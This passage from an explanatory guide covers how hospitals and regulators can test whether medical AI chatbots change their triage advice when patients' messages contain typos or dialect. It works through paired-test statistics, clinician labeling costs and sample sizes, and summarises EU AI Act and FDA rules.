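Some of these additions are medical evidence. Ness and colleagues acknowledge that family and regional history raise the chance of the other inherited disorders, although the curved cells in the boy's blood still point to sickle cell disease. The case therefore tests whether a model reaches the right diagnosis despite misleading evidence, not whether it ignores irrelevant wording.

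The researchers had physicians review the successful attacks and used a permutation test to check whether four selected successes could be due to chance. The lowest of the four p-values was just under 0.033. Testing four results makes it more likely that at least one p-value will be this low by chance, and a standard correction would raise it to about 0.13, so chance remains a plausible explanation.

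A hospital could revise test messages until the system fails, changing only their spelling, spacing and tone, and add every confirmed failure to its permanent test cases. It shouldn't report the success rate of this search as an error rate, because patients don't revise their messages this way.

### Checking that the facts stayed the same

A clinician who knows the test is about typos may approve every pair of texts without reading closely. It is better to present the task as proofreading and ask whether any difference between the two would matter to a doctor.

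The tester should also include some decoy pairs with a deliberately changed fact, such as "two days" instead of "two hours". If the clinicians miss a third of the decoys, their approval of the other pairs is weak evidence that the facts in those pairs are unchanged. Without decoys, it is hard to interpret a result like the one in Singh and colleagues' patient-voice study, where the physicians flagged no missing or altered facts.

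### Running the whole product

A product can react to typos differently from the model inside it, because it may correct spelling, search for documents using the patient's words, add hidden instructions or filter the reply. Tonneau and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 through OpenAI's developer interface, and they warn that for this kind of reason their results may not match what users see. Testers should therefore use the same interface as patients or clinicians.

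Some practical details can bias the comparison. If the product remembers earlier conversations, the first version of a message may influence the answer to the second, so each run needs a fresh account or an empty memory. If the product asks a follow-up question, the tester should give the same facts in both conversations. The tester should also send the clean and altered messages in random order, so that an unannounced update during the test affects both about equally.

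Each version of a prompt needs at least two runs to measure how much the answers vary when the prompt stays the same. This variation accounted for most of the disagreements in the test of leading questions by Yun and colleagues.

### A worked example

Suppose a hospital tests 400 messages. When it runs the clean versions twice, the advice differs in 24 cases (6%). The advice differs in 52 cases (13%) between the clean and misspelled versions. In 36 of these, the misspelled version leads to advice for less care, and in the other 16 to advice for more.

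| Question | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do typos make the advice less stable than a re-run does? | Excess flips: 52 − 24 | 28 cases, or 7 points |
| Do typos move the advice towards less care overall? | Net shift: 36 − 16 | 20 cases, or 5 points |
| Could the difference between 36 and 16 be chance? | McNemar's test | 7.7 (p ≈ 0.006) |

McNemar's test uses only the cases in which the advice changed. If typos don't favour either direction, each change is like a coin toss, and 52 tosses should give about 26 heads. With b changes in one direction and c in the other, the test statistic is:

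(b − c)² / (b + c) = (36 − 16)² / (36 + 16) = 400 / 52 ≈ 7.7

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time and one of 7.7 or more about 0.6% of the time, so the hospital can be fairly confident that typos shift this system's advice towards less care. The size of the effect is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 8.5 points.

Re-run noise cancels out of the net shift, though it makes a real imbalance harder to detect.

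McNemar's test can't detect changes that balance out, such as 26 in each direction. To check whether the excess flips could be chance, the hospital can apply the same formula to the cases that changed only with typos and those that changed only in the re-run. Suppose that 10 cases changed in both. Then 42 changed only with typos and 14 only in the re-run, which gives (42 − 14)² / (42 + 14) = 14. That difference is also very unlikely to be due to chance.

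### Judging how serious the changes are

None of these figures shows whether the new advice was wrong. For that, the hospital needs reference labels from clinicians. Suppose they produce these counts:

| | Patient needed care | Patient didn't need care |
|---|---|---|
| Advice moved towards less care (36) | 21 | 15 |
| Advice moved towards more care (16) | 6 | 10 |

Typos made the advice worse for 31 patients (21 + 10) and better for 21 (15 + 6), so accuracy fell by 10 cases, or 2.5 percentage points. The drop is modest, but 15 more patients missed care they needed, while 5 fewer got care they didn't need.

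Labeling the cases is the expensive part of testing. Gourabathina and colleagues paid medical students $60 an hour for MedPerturb, and each case took about five minutes, or about $5 per reading. At that rate, three readings of all 400 cases would cost $6,000, and physicians would charge more. A cheaper option is to label only the 52 changed cases, mixed with a similar number of unchanged ones so that the readers can't tell which are which. This is enough to sort the changes into better and worse, but not to measure overall accuracy.

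Each case in which the model drops a recommendation to seek emergency care deserves individual review, however few there are. A small test can easily miss these failures. If the model keeps the recommendation in all 50 emergencies tested, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. It takes roughly 300 emergencies without a failure to bring that upper limit down to 1%.

### How many cases it takes to show stability

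A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that a system is stable. Suppose the hospital had tested only 100 messages and found the same rates, with 9 changes towards less care and 4 towards more. The net shift would still be 5 percentage points, but McNemar's statistic would be 1.9 (p ≈ 0.17). A developer could report "no significant effect of typos" for the same system by running a smaller test.

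To support a claim of stability, the tester must choose the largest acceptable shift, called the *margin*, before seeing the results, and then show that the whole confidence interval for the shift lies below it. A tester who has already seen the results could choose a margin that the system passes.

Suppose the hospital accepts a net shift of less than 2 points towards less care. The number of cases it needs is roughly:

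n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / m²

Here m is the margin (0.02) and d is the share of cases where the advice differs between the two versions. The 1.96 corresponds to a 95% confidence interval, and the 0.84 gives a system with no net shift an 80% chance of passing.

| Share of cases that differ | Cases needed for a 2-point margin |
|---|---|
| 13%, as in the example | about 2,550 |
| 6%, re-run noise only | about 1,180 |

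With 400 cases, the margin of error is 2.4 points even if typos have no effect on a system's advice. That exceeds the 2-point limit, so the system could pass only if its advice happened to move slightly towards more care. Halving the limit to 1 point would quadruple the number of cases needed.

Extra runs can replace some of the additional cases. If typos affect nobody's advice, running each version three times and averaging the results reduces the number of cases needed from 1,180 to about 390. But if typos push some patients towards care and others away from it, extra runs won't remove those differences, and the test needs more patients.

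The hospital should also set a second margin for excess flips, because a limit on the net shift doesn't cover them. Two percentage points is 200 patients in a service that handles 10,000 such messages a month.

The hospital can't conclude from the overall result that the system is safe for every group of patients. If 40 of the 400 messages come from people with limited English, the same calculation gives a margin of error of about 11 points on their net shift, at the example's flip rate. The hospital can collect more of their messages in advance or report that it doesn't know how the system treats them.

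### Why one synthetic dialect says little about real speakers

Testers who have few messages from a particular group take a risk if they generate more, for example by having a model translate standard English into a dialect. When Tonneau and colleagues tested three models on 14.8 million prompts about health, pay and legal questions, their conclusions depended on which signal of race or gender they used.

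If all the signals for a group measured the same thing, they would shift a model's answers in similar ways. Different lists of first names did, with a correlation of about 0.99. African American English had the lowest correlation with the other signals, about 0.49. In 8 of the 9 combinations of model and topic, at least two signals led to clearly opposite conclusions about which race got the better outcome. A study that used only one signal would have contradicted the majority of signals 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender.

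The majority isn't necessarily right, since three of the signals were nearly interchangeable lists of names. Dialect is also closer to what people type than a hidden note such as "User is a Black male". Because the signals disagree, a single one isn't enough to answer the question, and it's still unclear which to trust.

The dialect seems to have affected the models through its wording as much as through any association with race. When asked to guess the user's race, OLMo2 never inferred from the dialect that a user was Black, yet the dialect affected its answers the most of the three models. Translation also changed the text's readability, which predicted the models' answers in all nine combinations.

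A synthetic dialect is therefore only one possible rewrite of a question, even when a native speaker has checked it, as in this study. Real speakers differ by age and region, and many switch to more standard English when they write to a doctor. A grammar check cannot show how often patients would send such a message. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic signals and reporting each one separately. A hospital would do even better to test with messages from its own patients.

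### Testing after launch

Before launch, a hospital can run the system silently on live messages for a few weeks while staff handle them as usual. After launch, it can take a weekly sample of misspelled messages, correct the spelling and run both versions outside the live system. Fifty pairs a week add up to 2,600 in a year, about the number needed for the 2-point margin.

That works only if the system stays the same all year. Many products use another company's model, which that company may replace at any time, and results from the old version may not apply to the new one. The hospital's contract should therefore require notice of updates and a version number in every record.

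After an update, the hospital should rerun a fixed set of cases to compare the versions directly. It should also test a fresh sample, since developers can tune a system to cases they have seen. The tests should include clean messages, because an update may change the advice on those even if the effect of typos stays the same.

Staff who report a suspected error should save the patient's message with its original spelling and line breaks, because a tidied copy can't be used to test whether the wording mattered.

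### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", including those that come from interaction with people. A patient's typo plausibly fits that description, although the article doesn't mention spelling. Developers must also state their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article sets no minimum score and doesn't specify whether the stated accuracy must cover misspelled text.

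These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, delayed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. For AI in medical devices, the start date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cooley. The Act separately lists emergency patient triage systems as high-risk, and the duties for those systems apply from 2 December 2027.

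MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) says the trade body wanted more than a delay and hoped lawmakers would apply the AI requirements through existing medical device law. Lawmakers exempted industrial AI but not medical devices.

Three provisions could still limit what Article 15 means for a hospital:

- A medical device counts as high-risk by this route only if device law requires an outside body to assess it.
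- By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where device law already gives equal protection, and it can limit Article 15 and other requirements in those cases.
- A system already on the market before the deadline is exempt unless its design changes significantly. It will matter a great deal whether a new underlying language model counts as such a change.

### What the FDA asks for

In the US, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) guidance, issued on 29 January, explains which software for health professionals counts as a medical device. It doesn't set out a robustness test. Software falls outside the definition if it meets four criteria:

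- it doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing;
- it works with medical information about a patient or from sources such as guidelines;
- it gives recommendations to a health professional;
- it lets that professional review the basis for the recommendations instead of relying mainly on them.

A tool that suggests a diagnosis to a doctor and shows its reasons could therefore avoid device regulation altogether, regardless of how it responds to typos. The guidance is also nonbinding.

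In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to the National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices*, it discusses how the same question, worded differently, can get different answers. Possible tests would check whether a device recognises urgent situations and performs consistently for the patients expected to use it. The agency is also considering silent trials, in which the output doesn't affect care.

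Another proposal is to assess these devices somewhat like trainee doctors, first on benchmarks and then in clinical use. The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* adds that developers might have to monitor the underlying model as well as their own product. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* reports that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before approval if devices were monitored more closely afterwards. Accepting that uncertainty would be risky here unless the monitoring included paired tests, because a clinic normally sees only one version of each message.

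The paper creates no new requirements. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported on 3 November that the paper had drawn hundreds of comments. The official in charge has said the goal is "formal policy guidance", according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, but none existed when that article appeared.

### Whether the rules cover consumer chatbots

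In both the EU and the US, whether medical device law covers a product depends largely on what its developer intends it to do. A general chatbot that its developer doesn't offer for a medical purpose will usually fall outside that law, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. The EU's AI Act still requires that users be told it is an AI, a duty that Cooley says took effect on 2 August 2026, but telling them doesn't make its advice more consistent.

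The FDA's exemption for professional software doesn't cover tools for patients. If such a tool meets the definition of a device, the agency's other digital health policies apply, and under some of them it chooses not to enforce the requirements. Boubker (2026) explains in *Digital Health Policy* that a separate policy excludes low-risk wellness products that make no claim to diagnose or treat disease. That exclusion easily covers tips on sleep or exercise but is a poor fit for advice on whether to go to the emergency room.

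OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment, but such statements may not always be enough. In its discussion paper, the FDA asks whether telling patients to "talk to your doctor" makes a tool's advice any less directive, according to Mondaq.

Anyone with access to ChatGPT Health, including outside researchers, could use its web page to test whether typos change its advice. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the effect of remarks by friends and family this way.
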